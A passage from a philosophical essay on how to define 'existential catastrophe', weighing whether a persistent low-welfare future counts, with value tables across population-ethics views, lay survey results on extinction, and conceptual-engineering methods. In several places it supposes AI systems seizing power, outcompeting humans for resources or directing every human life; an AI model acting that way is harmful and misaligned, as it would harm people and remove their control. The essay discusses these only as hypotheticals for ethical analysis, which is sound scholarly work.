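| Result of the event | Value | Loss | Counts if α is 50%? | Counts if α is 90%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent regime under which most lives are poor | 20 | 80 | Yes | No |
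| Ten thousand years of zero value in an otherwise good million years | 99 | 1 | No | No |
| AI systems flourish while humans live badly | 95 | 5 | No | No |
| Permanent misery that outweighs everything good | −50 | 150 | Yes | Yes |

The permanent regime worth 20 is close to what Vredenburgh had in mind, and whether it counts as an existential catastrophe depends on α. Greaves considers some vagueness here desirable, because the concept of existential catastrophe is vague. The vagueness would matter little if nearly all likely futures were either very good or almost worthless, because any reasonable α would then separate them the same way. Bostrom wrote that the concept is most useful under roughly those conditions.

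*Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, argues that likely futures are spread across a range of value rather than divided into neat categories. Groups with different values might each settle part of space, some using their resources well and others badly, so the whole could have any fraction of the possible value. If so, many low-welfare futures may lie near whatever threshold we choose.

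The paper also describes a case where a threshold leads to a worse decision. A strong world government would eliminate a 1% risk of extinction from bioterrorism but permanently reduce the value of civilisation by 5%. If the future is otherwise worth 100, its expected value is 99 without the government and 95 with it. Since a loss of 5% is not drastic, someone who only wanted to minimise the probability of an existential catastrophe would still choose the government.

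The paper recommends paying attention to a wider class of "grand challenges", where decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%. A decision that would prevent ten thousand worthless years in an otherwise good million years would qualify, since those years are 1% of the total.

### Long declines that end

Those ten thousand years are an existential catastrophe on a welfare-inclusive definition if human lives are bad enough throughout. If ten billion people are alive at any time and each lives for eighty years, over a trillion people live and die in these conditions. The period is still far too short to be an existential catastrophe on the value-based test.

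In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, Ord draws a curve of the value humanity achieves at each time. The area under the curve is the total value of the future, and a temporary decline is a dip. He notes that a typical species lasts about a million years and that the Earth will remain habitable for about a billion more. In a good future of a billion years, a dip to zero for ten thousand years removes only 0.001% of the area. The longer humanity can expect to survive, the longer a period of misery can last without counting as a large loss of value.

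This disagreement counts more against the welfare-inclusive definition, at least if that definition is meant to identify losses comparable to extinction. After ten thousand bad years, humanity would still have 99% of the value it could have expected, whereas after extinction it would have none. A minimum of a thousand years is long compared with a human life but very short compared with the future that extinction would prevent. Someone who rejects adding up value over time could still defend the shorter minimum, but they would need another reason to treat the two outcomes as comparable.

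The condition of permanence, however, seems to exclude too much. Suppose humanity spends 600,000 years in a worthless state and then has 400,000 good years. It has lost 60% of the value of the whole period, enough to satisfy the formula if α is 50%. But the loss is not permanent in the sense needed to exclude the sadist, because all the value still to come is intact once the bad period ends. It is hard to see why 600,000 wasted years should not count when a permanent decline of the same total size would. Dropping the condition would bring back the case of the sadist, but that case is so unrealistic that this seems a smaller problem.

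Requiring the loss to be permanent can exclude even human extinction. In a 2024 commentary on Greaves's paper, Vasco Grilo points out that another intelligent and sentient species might evolve after humans died out, which would make the loss temporary. He estimated that if an asteroid impact like the one 66 million years ago killed everyone, the chance of an existential catastrophe would be only about 0.05%. He assumed that a new intelligent species would take 132 million years to evolve on average and would have a billion years to do so. The 132 million years is little more than a guess based on one interval in the history of life, so the 0.05% estimate deserves very little confidence. But if such a species would create as much value as humans, human extinction might not be an existential catastrophe on Greaves's definition.

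### Miserable humans among flourishing minds

Loss-of-potential definitions have always covered more than human welfare. Ord explained in *The Precipice* that his focus on humanity did not exclude the value of other animals, the environment or creatures elsewhere in the cosmos. He singled out humans because they are the only beings we know of that respond to moral reasons and can decide to do what is best. Humanity's potential therefore includes everything of value it could create or protect, for itself or for others.

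This matters for Vredenburgh's scenario, in which AI systems leave humans too little to live well. If the AI systems are conscious and flourish, the future might be worth 95, so it would not count as an existential catastrophe. It would count if they are not conscious and create nothing of value, because the future would then be worth close to 0, even though humans would be no more miserable than in the first case. On a value-based test, we might have to solve the problem of machine consciousness before we could say whether humanity had suffered an existential catastrophe. Greaves goes further and accepts that AI systems without consciousness could replace humanity without an existential catastrophe, provided they then created large numbers of other beings with high welfare.

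Good human lives are not enough to prevent an existential catastrophe on this approach either. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes a superintelligent AI that takes power and creates a future of almost no value, but conserves humans as we have conserved giant pandas. These humans could be healthy and comfortable, yet the outcome would still be an existential catastrophe because so much other potential value would be lost.

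The value-based test is the better guide to how good the future would be for everyone, since a future worth 95 is much closer to one worth 100 than to extinction. But it is a poor way to tell whether humanity has suffered a disaster, because if ten billion people live wretchedly forever, the happiness of other beings does nothing for them.

A supporter of the value-based test could try to account for this by giving inequality a negative value, which Ord's framework allows. The future would then be worth less than 95, but the loss might still be too small to count as an existential catastrophe. Ord also acknowledges that his framework does not cover parts of morality unrelated to value, such as personal freedoms and unbreakable rules. If it is wrong to take what people need in order to benefit others, the AI systems in this scenario may have wronged humanity even if the universe contains more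 value as a result.

### Large populations with poor lives

A future can also contain so many people that total welfare is high even though each life is poor. Suppose we expect ten billion people to be alive at any time, each with a welfare of 50 on a scale from −100 to 100. An event instead leads to a population of a trillion for the same length of time, each person with a welfare of 1. Every life is slightly good for the person who lives it, but its welfare is well below the threshold of 10 in the broad version of a persistent low-welfare future.

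We can't apply the value-based test until we decide how to value populations of different sizes. Ord's framework is compatible with several views, including totalism and a view that values average welfare at each time. It is also compatible with a critical-level view, on which a life adds value only if its welfare exceeds some positive level. The table sets the value of the expected future at 100 on each view and uses a critical level of 5.

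| View | Value of a trillion lives at 1 | Result if α is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Totalism | 200 | Not a catastrophe |
| Average welfare at each time | 2 | Catastrophe |
| Critical level of 5 | About −890 | Catastrophe |

On totalism, the event doubles the value of the future, so it meets Greaves's definition of an existential eucatastrophe, but it is an existential catastrophe on the broad welfare-inclusive definition. For Cotton-Barratt and Ord, "value" means whatever we care about, so the test does not require totalism. Anyone who thinks the larger population is a terrible result can keep the test and adopt a different view of population.

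The broad welfare-inclusive definition looks weaker here, because neither the number of people nor the fact that their lives are worth living affects whether a future counts as an existential catastrophe. Its supporters would have to explain why a trillion lives worth living should be classed with no lives at all. The strict version avoids this problem because it requires most lives to be bad for the people living them. If every life has negative welfare, adding more lives makes the future worse on totalism too.

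### Misery that people already expect

When prospects are already bad, a terrible outcome can look like a small loss of expected value. Suppose there is a 90% chance of a permanent low-welfare future worth 20 and a 10% chance of a good future worth 100. The expected value is 28. An event that makes the low-welfare future certain removes only 8, or about 29%. With α at 50%, this is not an existential catastrophe. If the good future had been almost certain, the same event would have removed nearly 80.

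Greaves notes that, in general, when a bad outcome is already very likely, its arrival does not count as an existential catastrophe, although avoiding it would count as an existential eucatastrophe. This result may be acceptable for deciding what to do, since people would still have strong reasons to pursue the good future. It is less acceptable for classifying outcomes, because permanent misery is just as bad for a society that expected it.

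Here "potential" seems to mean something that expected value does not capture. If humanity could have had a future worth 100 but ends up with one worth 20, it has lost potential, however likely the worse future was. Cotton-Barratt and Ord read Bostrom's definition as this kind of comparison with the most optimistic future humanity could reach. A defender of expected value could look for an earlier event that made the low-welfare future so likely and call that event the catastrophe. This would work for a society whose prospects were once good. If they had never been good, there would be no such event, and by the expected-value definition humanity could live in misery forever without an existential catastrophe.

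## Whether a low-welfare future can be as bad as extinction

Vredenburgh's case for counting low welfare does not depend on lost potential or lost expected value. It rests on a comparison with recognised existential catastrophes, and has three premises:

1. The survival premise: humans could survive with an unacceptably low average level of wellbeing.
2. The parity premise: average wellbeing could be so low that this outcome is on a par with extinction, or with a serious and widespread loss of autonomy.
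3. The classification premise: an outcome on a par with recognised existential catastrophes should be classed with them.

Vredenburgh supports the survival premise by describing how AI systems might compete with humans for resources. She gives no separate argument for the parity premise, perhaps because some version of it is hard to deny. Fanciullo (2024), in *Why prevent human extinction?*, compares extinction with a future in which people are born indefinitely into miserable lives with no chance of improving. He thinks we should clearly prefer extinction. If he is right, welfare can fall low enough to make survival at least as bad as extinction, and the parity premise is true. It is still unclear how low welfare has to fall, and whether lives that are poor but still slightly worth living would be bad enough.

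It is easier to argue that a low-welfare future is as bad as a loss of autonomy than that it is as bad as extinction. Cappelen and his co-authors already count loss of autonomy as a way for humanity to fail to survive, even if people stay alive. It would be odd for them to count ten billion people who cannot direct their lives but exclude ten billion whose lives are just as bad for another reason. This argument does not apply to someone who counts only extinction, and it does not show that either outcome is as bad as extinction.

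### Ten trillion lives

Suppose ten trillion people could live in the future. They might all have a welfare of 50, 1 or −1 on the scale from −100 to 100, or humanity might go extinct and none of them would exist. Like Fanciullo, we can assume that the last generation has no children and lives out its natural life, so that we can leave aside the deaths a violent extinction would cause.

The table gives the value of each outcome in trillions. The last two rows depend on how much happiness and suffering each life contains, assumed here to be 60 units of happiness and 10 of suffering at welfare level 50, 10 and 9 at level 1, and 9 and 10 at level −1.

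| View | Everyone at 50 | Everyone at 1 | Everyone at −1 | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Totalism | 500 | 10 | −10 | 0 |
| Critical level of 5 | 450 | −40 | −60 | 0 |
| Suffering counts double | 400 | −80 | −110 | 0 |
| Only suffering counts | −100 | −90 | −100 | 0 |

On totalism, a future at welfare 1 loses 490 of the 500 trillion units of welfare in the best outcome, or 98%. Extinction loses all of them. Measured against the best outcome, the low-welfare future is therefore almost as bad as extinction. But it is still much better in absolute terms, because it contains ten trillion units of welfare, as much as 200 billion people would have at 50. A totalist can call the two outcomes roughly on a par, but has to add that choosing extinction to avoid the low-welfare future would be a terrible mistake. If welfare were −1 instead, extinction would be better.

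On totalism, a large enough population changes the answer, as in the earlier case of a trillion poor lives. With 500 trillion people at welfare 1, there would be no loss, and one more person would make this future better than the one with welfare at 50. Parfit called this kind of result the Repugnant Conclusion: for any population with excellent lives, some much larger population whose lives are barely worth living would be better. Vredenburgh's scenario probably would not lead to such a large population, because people in it are short of resources.

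Some totalists try to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion by measuring welfare with two numbers. Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, describes a view on which one number represents higher goods and the other lower pleasures. We total each separately, rank outcomes by their higher goods, and use lower pleasures only to break ties. If lives at welfare 1 contain only lower pleasures, no number of them can make up for the loss of the future at 50. Their future is still better than extinction, but it has lost all the higher goods. This view fits the parity premise better than ordinary totalism does, but only if poor lives contain no higher goods at all. If each contains a little friendship or understanding, a large enough population can again make up the difference.

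A critical-level view implies more directly that a low-welfare future can be as bad as extinction. With a critical level of 5, each life at welfare 1 contributes −4, so ten trillion of them are worth −40 trillion, and the future is worse than extinction even though every life in it is worth living. Mogensen gives two reasons why philosophers have been led to such views. The views avoid the Repugnant Conclusion, and they give weight to long lives, ranking one life at 10 above two shorter lives at 5 each.

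These views also have a serious problem. As Fanciullo notes, critics have shown that they lead to "sadistic conclusions". With a critical level of 5, a life at −100 contributes −105, so 380 billion people in the worst possible misery would be worth −39.9 trillion. That is slightly better than ten trillion people at welfare 1, who would be worth −40 trillion even though their lives are all worth living. Anyone who uses a critical level to argue that a future at welfare 1 is worse than extinction has to accept this comparison too.

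### Giving suffering more weight

Many people think that relieving suffering matters more than adding happiness. If suffering counts double, a life with 10 units of happiness and 9 of suffering is worth −8, so the future at 1 is much worse than extinction, though the future at 50 is still very good. A moderate view like this treats extinction as a great loss and the low-welfare future as a greater one, which is more than the parity premise needs. Mogensen observes that the extra weight could also be part of a theory of individual welfare. People in the low-welfare future would then not have a welfare of 1, because their lives would be bad for them.

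Negative utilitarianism goes further and counts only suffering, so every future with any suffering in it is worse than extinction, including the one at 50. With the figures above, the future at 50 is slightly worse than the future at 1, because the flourishing people suffer a little more in total. A negative utilitarian agrees that a low-welfare future is at least as bad as extinction, but has no reason to regard extinction as a catastrophe. The philosopher R. N. Smart objected that on this view it would be good to kill everyone painlessly. Mogensen replies that the view recommends ending humanity only if that would reduce suffering overall, including the suffering of animals, but he adds that few contemporary philosophers take negative utilitarianism seriously.

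Prioritarianism holds that benefits matter more the worse off a person is. Suppose a life at welfare *w* has a value of 1 − e<sup>−*w*/25</sup>. The future at 1 then keeps about 4.5% of the value of the future at 50, compared with 2% on totalism, because the first few units of welfare count for more than later ones. This puts it slightly further from extinction. Below zero the effect reverses, and a life at −50 is about seven times as bad as a life at 50 is good. Prioritarianism therefore supports the parity premise only for futures that contain bad lives.

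### Average views and the people who have already lived

On an average view, one outcome is better than another if the average welfare of everyone who ever lives is higher. Past people count toward this average, so a new population improves on extinction only if its average welfare is higher than theirs. The table compares two assumptions about how well past people lived, with their number assumed to be 100 billion.

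| Average welfare of past people | Future at 50 | Future at 1 | Future at −1 | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 49.6 | 1.1 | −0.9 | 10 |
| −5 | 49.5 | 0.9 | −1.0 | −5 |

On an average view, a future of lives at 1 is worse than extinction if past lives were modestly good, because it lowers the average from 10 to about 1. If past lives were worse than −1, even ten trillion lives at −1 are better than extinction because they raise the average. Parfit used a case like this against average views. In his Hell Three, most people have lives much worse than nothing, and tyrants promise that if these people have children, the children will suffer slightly less. Average views imply that it would be better to have the children.

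The second row may describe the actual world. Mogensen points out that if animals count, wild animals make up most of the lives lived so far, and there are reasons to fear that their average welfare is negative, though he does not find them conclusive. Still, it is strange that how extinction compares with a future of human misery should depend on how well fish and insects lived long before humans existed.

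Mogensen also reports experiments he helped conduct, which found some sympathy for judging populations by their average welfare among people without philosophical training. Participants who compared concrete populations tended to judge it good to add people with negative welfare if this raised the average. Asked in the abstract, participants tended to call it bad to create such people, but only mildly, with an average rating of 3.31 on a scale where 1 was very bad and 4 was neutral. These results make it risky to treat intuitions about large unhappy populations as strong evidence for any theory.

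### People who would otherwise never exist

Person-affecting views hold, roughly, that an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone. If humanity died out because people stopped having children, no future people would be harmed, because none would exist. Many people combine this thought with the procreation asymmetry, on which adding a bad life makes the world worse but adding a good life makes it neither better nor worse. On the asymmetry, a future at welfare level −1 is worse than extinction, but a future at 1 or 50 is neither better nor worse than extinction.

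Mogensen shows that a single bad life need not make survival worse than extinction, even if good lives add no value. If a world contains one person, whose welfare is 5, adding two people at welfare 1 does not make it worse, because both lives are worth living. Suppose the added lives were instead at −1 and 5. The same people would exist, and one would gain 4 while the other lost 2, so this would plausibly be an improvement. If so, adding a bad life and a good life together does not make the original world worse. Good lives can therefore offset some bad ones without having positive value of their own, and the asymmetry does not settle whether a future with both is worse than extinction.

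A person-affecting view may not even rank the future at 50 above the future at 1, because the two futures would probably contain different people. A takeover by AI systems would change who meets whom and when they have children, so within a few generations nobody alive would have existed without the takeover. Someone with a welfare of 1 in the resulting world cannot complain that they could have had 50, because in the better world they would never have been born. Parfit called this the non-identity problem, and he took it to show that an outcome can be worse without being worse for anyone.

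Someone who holds a strict person-affecting view has to judge both disasters mainly by their effects on the people alive when they begin. A violent extinction deprives those people of the rest of their lives. A low-welfare future leaves them with years that are barely worth living, which is nearly as great a loss. The two outcomes could then be about equally bad, but each would be a disaster for the several billion people alive at the time, not for trillions of future people.

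### The value of humanity's existence

So far the comparison has counted only the welfare of individuals. Several philosophers believe that humanity's survival has some further value, which extinction would destroy and a low-welfare future might preserve. Fanciullo discusses three such views. Johann Frick argues that humanity is valuable for its own sake, as great works of art and natural wonders are. Samuel Scheffler argues that the value of humanity itself gives us reason to extend the chain of generations. Patrick Kaczmarek and Simon Beard argue that people in the past made sacrifices for the sake of future generations, and that those sacrifices will have been in vain if no such generations exist.

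Such an additional value could greatly affect the parity premise. Suppose we accept totalism for welfare and add 20 trillion units for humanity's continued existence. The future at −1 is then worth 10 trillion, so it is better than extinction even though every life in it is bad. If the additional value is only 4 trillion, the same future is worth −6 trillion, and extinction is better.

But the philosophers who defend this value do not think survival alone secures it. Fanciullo quotes Frick's view that humanity should survive "in a flourishing state". Kaczmarek and Beard require that future people have lives worth living. Finneron-Burns, in *‘Humanity’*, examines a case she calls Hell on Earth, in which every human life is wretched, perhaps because of a climate disaster or a totalitarian world government. If flourishing is part of what "humanity" means, humanity has already ended in this case,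 although the species survives. If flourishing is only what makes humanity valuable, humanity still exists but has lost its value. Either way, she concludes, Frick should accept that extinction would not be bad there.

Frick's view therefore supports Vredenburgh more than it first appears to. If humanity's special value depends on flourishing, universal misery would destroy that value as completely as extinction would. The value gives us reason to think extinction is worse only if people in the low-welfare future live poorly but still well enough to preserve it.

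Fanciullo argues that we should not accept any such additional value. He imagines a future in which every life is barely not worth living, then makes the lives barely worth living one at a time until all of them are. Defenders of additional value presumably think the first future is worse than extinction and the last is better, so survival must stop being worse at some point in between. If ten trillion lives change from −1 to 1 and the additional value is four trillion, that point comes when seven trillion lives are bad and three trillion are good. Fanciullo objects that nothing could justify choosing this point over any other.

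Defenders could say that the additional value disappears as soon as total welfare is negative. When exactly half the lives are good, total welfare is zero and the additional value would make survival better than extinction, but one more bad life would eliminate that value. Fanciullo replies that a value this fragile hardly matters, since it amounts to the difference between one barely good life and one barely bad one.

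Survival and extinction might instead be imprecisely equal over part of the range. Parfit illustrates imprecise equality with Einstein and Bach. Neither was clearly the greater genius, and one more paper by Einstein would not have changed that, so they were not exactly equal either. Similarly, a future with slightly more bad lives than good ones might be neither better nor worse than extinction. Fanciullo answers that the imprecise equality must end somewhere, and that its defenders cannot justify that end point any better than they could justify a single turning point.

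This objection seems to prove too much, because anyone who values two different things faces the same difficulty. A person who values both equality and prosperity cannot say exactly how much inequality a given gain in income would justify, but that doesn't mean one of the two has no value. A view that counts only welfare does have a principled dividing line at zero, but the wide spread of survey estimates suggests that nobody can locate that line precisely either. Fanciullo's argument shows that the value of humanity's existence would be hard to measure, but it gives little reason to think that the value is zero.

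Mogensen gives another reason for doubt, which is that the case for conserving valuable things applies only to things that are valuable on the whole, and humans are capable of great evil as well as great achievement. Robert Nozick thought that after the Holocaust, the end of humankind would no longer be a special tragedy. This worry would be especially serious if humans had created the low-welfare future by oppressing one another, and weaker if an AI system had caused it, because the people who suffered would not be to blame.

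Some philosophers instead locate value in achievements such as art, science and moral progress. On such a view, the value of a future can be separate from the welfare of the people in it, so a miserable society that produced great mathematics might be far better than extinction. As Mogensen explains, achievement is usually thought to have no negative counterpart in the way that pleasure has pain, so misery does not directly reduce it. Someone who cared only about total achievement could never regard a low-welfare future as worse than extinction, but they could regard any future, even a contented one, as equally bad if nobody in it achieved anything.

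### Extinction as a benchmark

Under the classification premise, recognised existential catastrophes are a standard of comparison. If extinction is the standard, the premise, like Greaves's formula, picks out very bad events only if extinction is very bad. Someone could deny that extinction is very bad because they hold a person-affecting view, give strong priority to reducing suffering, or are concerned about how humans treat animals.

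Suppose someone accepts a critical level of 5 and expects ten trillion future people to have a welfare of 5.1. The future is then worth 1 trillion, and extinction would remove all of that value. A fall in average welfare from 5.1 to 5 would remove just as much, so if extinction is an existential catastrophe because of the value it removes, a drop of a tenth of a point would be one too.

Greaves notes that people who doubt that extinction is bad may still want a wide concept of existential catastrophe, and may well think that a permanent totalitarian takeover qualifies. They would need a different benchmark, which would probably depend on the reason for their doubt. Someone worried about animals, for example, could count only the value of human lives and ask how much of that value an event would destroy. By that standard, a low-welfare future would rank close to extinction, whatever happened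 to other species. Greaves does not propose a benchmark for people with other reasons for doubt.

Vredenburgh's comparison with loss of autonomy might offer a benchmark. Someone who thinks extinction by childlessness is no tragedy can still be horrified by a world in which nobody directs their own life. But a hedonist may see little wrong with that world if its inhabitants are happy, so this benchmark also depends on a disputed theory.

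Even for those who think extinction is terrible, how bad it is depends on what would have happened otherwise. Suppose an AI takeover will either kill everyone or leave ten trillion people at welfare 1. On totalism, total welfare is then only 10 trillion lower if everyone dies than if they survive the takeover, although it is 500 trillion lower than if the same number of people lived at welfare 50. Mogensen discusses a similar problem about individual deaths. A young person steps into the road and a bus kills her. If she had narrowly survived the crash, she would have died of her injuries a few weeks later, so compared with that outcome her death was no great loss. To see why it was tragic, we have to compare it with what would have happened if there had been no crash. In the same way, we should compare extinction with a future in which the threat never arose. Otherwise, extinction will look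 less serious whenever survival would also go badly.

The classification premise has a further difficulty if it covers every outcome as bad as extinction. Greaves excludes her case of the powerful sadist because the harm ends, although the total loss could match that from extinction, so equal badness is not enough on her definition. Vredenburgh could add that the outcome must last, as Cappelen and his co-authors did with the words "long-term", but then classification would depend partly on duration, whereas her argument based it on badness. Whether equal badness should settle a definition depends on what the definition is for.

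### How people judge extinction

*Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) tested how widely people share the benchmark. It surveyed three small samples, two American and one Chinese, of 143 to 251 people each. Between 66% and 70% of participants thought it would be bad if humanity went extinct within the next century, 21–27% thought it neither good nor bad, and 7–9% thought it good. On these figures, about a third of people would not accept extinction as a standard for what counts as terrible.

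People can also call extinction bad without thinking it is far worse than other disasters. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested this with a thought experiment adapted from Parfit. Participants considered three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of the world's population, and one that kills everyone. Most ranked them in that order from best to worst. The researchers then asked those participants whether the difference was greater between no catastrophe and 80% dying, or between 80% and 100% dying. Those who chose the latter regarded extinction as uniquely bad, since they thought losing the last 20% of humanity was worse than losing the first 80%.

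The researchers randomly assigned participants to different versions of the question. One replaced humans with zebras, and another replaced death with sterility. A third reminded participants to consider the long-term consequences, including the possibility of recovery after 80% had died. A fourth told them that if humanity survived, it would have a very long future that was better than today "in every conceivable way", with no war, crime or depression. The table shows the share of participants who found extinction uniquely bad.

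| Version of the question | British public | American public | Oxford students | People focused on existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Sterility | 47% | 29% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Long-term consequences | 50% | 39% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Very good future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

The study surveyed 1,251 members of the British public, 855 members of the American public, 196 students, and 71 people who put reducing existential risk above all other causes. Schubert and colleagues concluded that most people focus on the immediate deaths and neglect the future, but care about its quality once they consider it. Among the British public, describing a very good future more than tripled the share who found extinction uniquely bad. In the two public samples, every change from the standard question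 was statistically significant except the one for sterility among Americans.

Part of this shift may have come from other features of the description. The version with a very good future also stated that humanity would recover if 80% died, and that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture. The reminder about long-term consequences changed many people's answers too, without mentioning a utopia. But the description of a very good future had a significantly larger effect than the reminder, so the promised quality of life probably explains some of the difference.

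In a separate study of 183 Americans, Schubert and colleagues found that those who expected a better future also rated extinction as worse, with a correlation of 0.51. This fits the idea behind the parity premise, that survival is worth less the worse people's lives will be. But none of the versions described a future in which humanity survives and lives badly, so the experiments do not show how low people think welfare must fall before survival is no better than extinction.

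## Choosing a definition by conceptual engineering

Two people can agree about how bad a persistent low-welfare future would be and still disagree about whether to call it an existential catastrophe. To address this disagreement, Cappelen and colleagues compare precisifications of "existential risk", or ways of making the term exact, by how useful they are for different purposes. They do not think the disagreement should be settled by looking for "a uniquely correct pre-theoretic meaning", one the term had before anyone theorised about it.

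This claim allows that some definitions may be useless for every purpose, and that one may be best for all of them. We can't use it to decide whether to accept Vredenburgh's proposal, because Cappelen and his co-authors do not list the purposes or match definitions to them. They take the same attitude to their own list of survival stories, which they regard as a useful way to divide up possible futures and expect later work to refine. When the philosopher Leonard Dung suggested that humanity might survive because well-behaved AI systems would hold dangerous ones in check, they were happy to add this as a fifth story.

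Bostrom explicitly defined "existential risk" in 2002, but that doesn't make his definition the correct one. He later revised it, and people who now have other uses for the term don't have to follow his original wording.

### Explication and the purposes of a concept

In the mid-twentieth century, before the term "conceptual engineering" was in use, the philosopher Rudolf Carnap described a method he called explication, which replaces a concept with a clearer and more exact one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology*, the work begins with examples and informal explanations that pick out the relevant uses of the old concept. Alfred Tarski's explication of truth, for instance, covers "true sentence" but not "true friend". Carnap then assessed the new concept by four criteria, all of them matters of degree.

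| Criterion | Requirement | Application to "existential risk" |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity | The new concept preserves the intended uses of the old one, though considerable differences are allowed | Extinction should count, and most writers would also include a permanent global tyranny |
| Exactness | It is clearer when the concept applies | "Premature extinction" is more exact than "drastic loss of potential" |
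| Fruitfulness | The concept helps people state general claims and connect them with established theories | A definition in terms of expected value connects the term with decision theory |
| Simplicity | Among concepts that do equally well on the other criteria, the simplest is preferable | A definition that needs a welfare threshold, a share of the population and a minimum duration is complicated |

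These criteria can conflict. People once called whales fish, but biologists excluded them because a concept of fish without whales was more useful in biology. They gave up some similarity to gain fruitfulness. Someone who restricts existential risk to extinction gives up similarity to gain exactness and simplicity. On Carnap's approach, neither choice is correct or incorrect, and one concept can have several explications for different purposes.

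Carnap also noticed that scientific concepts often develop from a classification ("warm") to a comparison ("warmer than") and then to a number (a temperature). Greaves's formula gives the fraction of expected value that an event would destroy, then uses the cut-off α to turn this number back into a yes-or-no classification. For some purposes the cut-off may be unnecessary, just as a weather forecast can give the temperature without defining "warm".

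Carnap's best-known explications were of concepts from logic and science. Sally Haslanger took a similar approach to social concepts in her 2000 paper "Gender and Race: (What) Are They? (What) Do We Want Them To Be?" Her method, known as ameliorative inquiry, is to identify the purposes a concept should ideally serve and then revise the concept to serve them better. She analysed the concept of a woman in terms of oppression, as part of a project aimed at social justice.

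In *Fixing Language* (2018), Cappelen described conceptual engineering as assessing and improving our representational devices, such as words and concepts. In *What is Conceptual Engineering and What Should It Be?* (2020), Chalmers defines it more widely as the design, implementation and evaluation of concepts, because engineers build new bridges as well as repairing old ones. Bostrom designed the concept of existential risk in 2002, and Vredenburgh proposed a repair to it. Designing a welfare-inclusive definition takes a few sentences, but evaluating it requires some idea of what it is for, and implementing it means getting other people to use it.

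### Thresholds and criteria

"Precisification" can mean setting a threshold for a criterion that people already accept. If an existential catastrophe is a drastic loss of value, for example, we can ask whether a loss of 50% is enough or whether it must be 90%. It can also mean choosing the criterion itself, which might be humanity's existence, the value of its future, people's autonomy or their welfare.

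Carnap's work on confirmation illustrates the difference. Scientists say that evidence confirms a hypothesis, but this can mean two things. Evidence *E* absolutely confirms hypothesis *H* if the probability of *H* given *E* exceeds some threshold. It incrementally confirms *H* if *H* is more probable given *E* than it was before. Suppose the threshold is 90%, and a medical test raises the probability that a patient has a rare disease from 1% to 20%. The result confirms the diagnosis incrementally but not absolutely. A result that lowers the probability of a diagnosis from 97% to 95% confirms it absolutely but not incrementally. Changing the 90% threshold would alter which hypotheses are absolutely confirmed, but would never turn absolute confirmation into incremental confirmation.

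People can easily confuse two criteria that share a name. Carl Hempel showed that several apparently obvious principles about confirmation together imply that every statement confirms every other. Carnap traced this absurd result to mixing principles about absolute confirmation with principles about incremental confirmation. He later admitted that he had not properly separated the two in some of his earlier work.

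A similar mistake is possible with existential risk. On a loss-of-potential definition, humanity can't recover from an existential catastrophe, while on a welfare-inclusive definition, a thousand years of misery can be one. Someone who accepts both statements without noticing the change of definition will invalidly infer that humanity can't recover from a thousand years of misery.

We also cannot include low welfare just by adjusting the threshold for lost value. In the earlier example of AI systems that flourish while humans live badly, the future keeps 95% of its value. Lowering α to 4% would make this an existential catastrophe, but it would also include a world government that permanently reduces civilisation's value by 5%, however well people live under it. People who find the first case catastrophic are applying a criterion other than lost value.

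Disagreements about thresholds are usually easier to manage than disagreements about whether to use autonomy or welfare, because a researcher can report results for both 50% and 90%. Autonomy and welfare have no halfway point between them. A definition can join them with "or", as *AI Survival Stories* does with extinction, near-extinction and loss of autonomy, but whoever uses such a definition should be able to explain why these outcomes belong together.

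### Replacing the term with numbered ones

In *Verbal Disputes*, Chalmers offers a way to find out how much of a disagreement is about words. He begins with an example from William James. A man walks around a tree while a squirrel moves around the trunk, always keeping the tree between them. People argue about whether the man goes round the squirrel. He does if this means being north, east, south and west of it in turn, but not if it means being in front of it, beside it and then behind it. Once the people arguing separate the two meanings, they have nothing left to disagree about.

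Chalmers calls a dispute verbal if it arises wholly because the parties disagree about what a word means. To test for this, he bans the word and asks whether the parties can still state a disagreement that was part of the original dispute. If they can, the dispute was not wholly verbal; otherwise it probably was. When people are arguing about what something is, he replaces the disputed term with numbered terms, one for each proposed definition.

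"Existential catastrophe" can be replaced with four such terms:

- Catastrophe₁ is the premature end of humanity, or of its successors.
- Catastrophe₂ is the permanent loss of a large fraction of the expected value of humanity's future.
- Catastrophe₃ is extinction, near-extinction or loss of autonomy.
- Catastrophe₄ is any outcome covered by catastrophe₃, or a persistent low-welfare future.

The table applies them to four possible futures, on the assumption that extinction would be very bad.

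| Future | Catastrophe₁ | Catastrophe₂ | Catastrophe₃ | Catastrophe₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone dies next year and humanity has no successors | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| People make their own choices but live very badly for two thousand years, then recover fully | No | No | No | Yes |
| People live freely and comfortably but never advance beyond present technology | No | Yes, if a far better future was likely | No | No |
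| AI systems direct every human life for ever, and people are content | No | Depends on what else the future contains | Yes | Yes |

Vredenburgh and Cappelen's group could agree on every entry in this table. Since Cappelen and his co-authors accept that they left out low welfare and that other definitions may be useful, the question of what the term "really" means does not divide them much. Three kinds of disagreement can remain without the term:

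- Value: how bad would a persistent low-welfare future be compared with extinction? A totalist and someone who accepts a critical level may give different answers, whatever they call the outcome.
- Probability: how likely is such a future? Vredenburgh thinks competition for resources might leave people alive but badly off, while Cappelen and his co-authors doubt that the competition would stop there.
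- Priorities: how much money and attention should go to preventing it? The answer depends partly on value and probability, but also on how much anyone can do about it.

Whether a dispute is verbal also depends on who is having it. If two totalists agree about the value and probability of every future, and want to spend the same amount on preventing each, any disagreement about whether lasting misery is "existential" is only verbal. Vredenburgh's disagreement with a strict defender of the value-based test may be substantive, because the defender may think human misery matters only as part of a larger total, while Vredenburgh may think it matters in its own right.

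Sometimes the replacement terms are also in dispute, and then we have to repeat the procedure. "Welfare" is an obvious candidate, because two people might agree about everything the citizens of *Brave New World* feel, want and do, but disagree about whether their lives go well. Chalmers allows that some words express such basic concepts that banning them leaves no way to state a real disagreement. His example is "good" in a language with no other moral terms. If "going well for someone" is similarly basic, the dispute about Huxley's citizens is real even if nobody can put it in other words.

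### When the word itself matters

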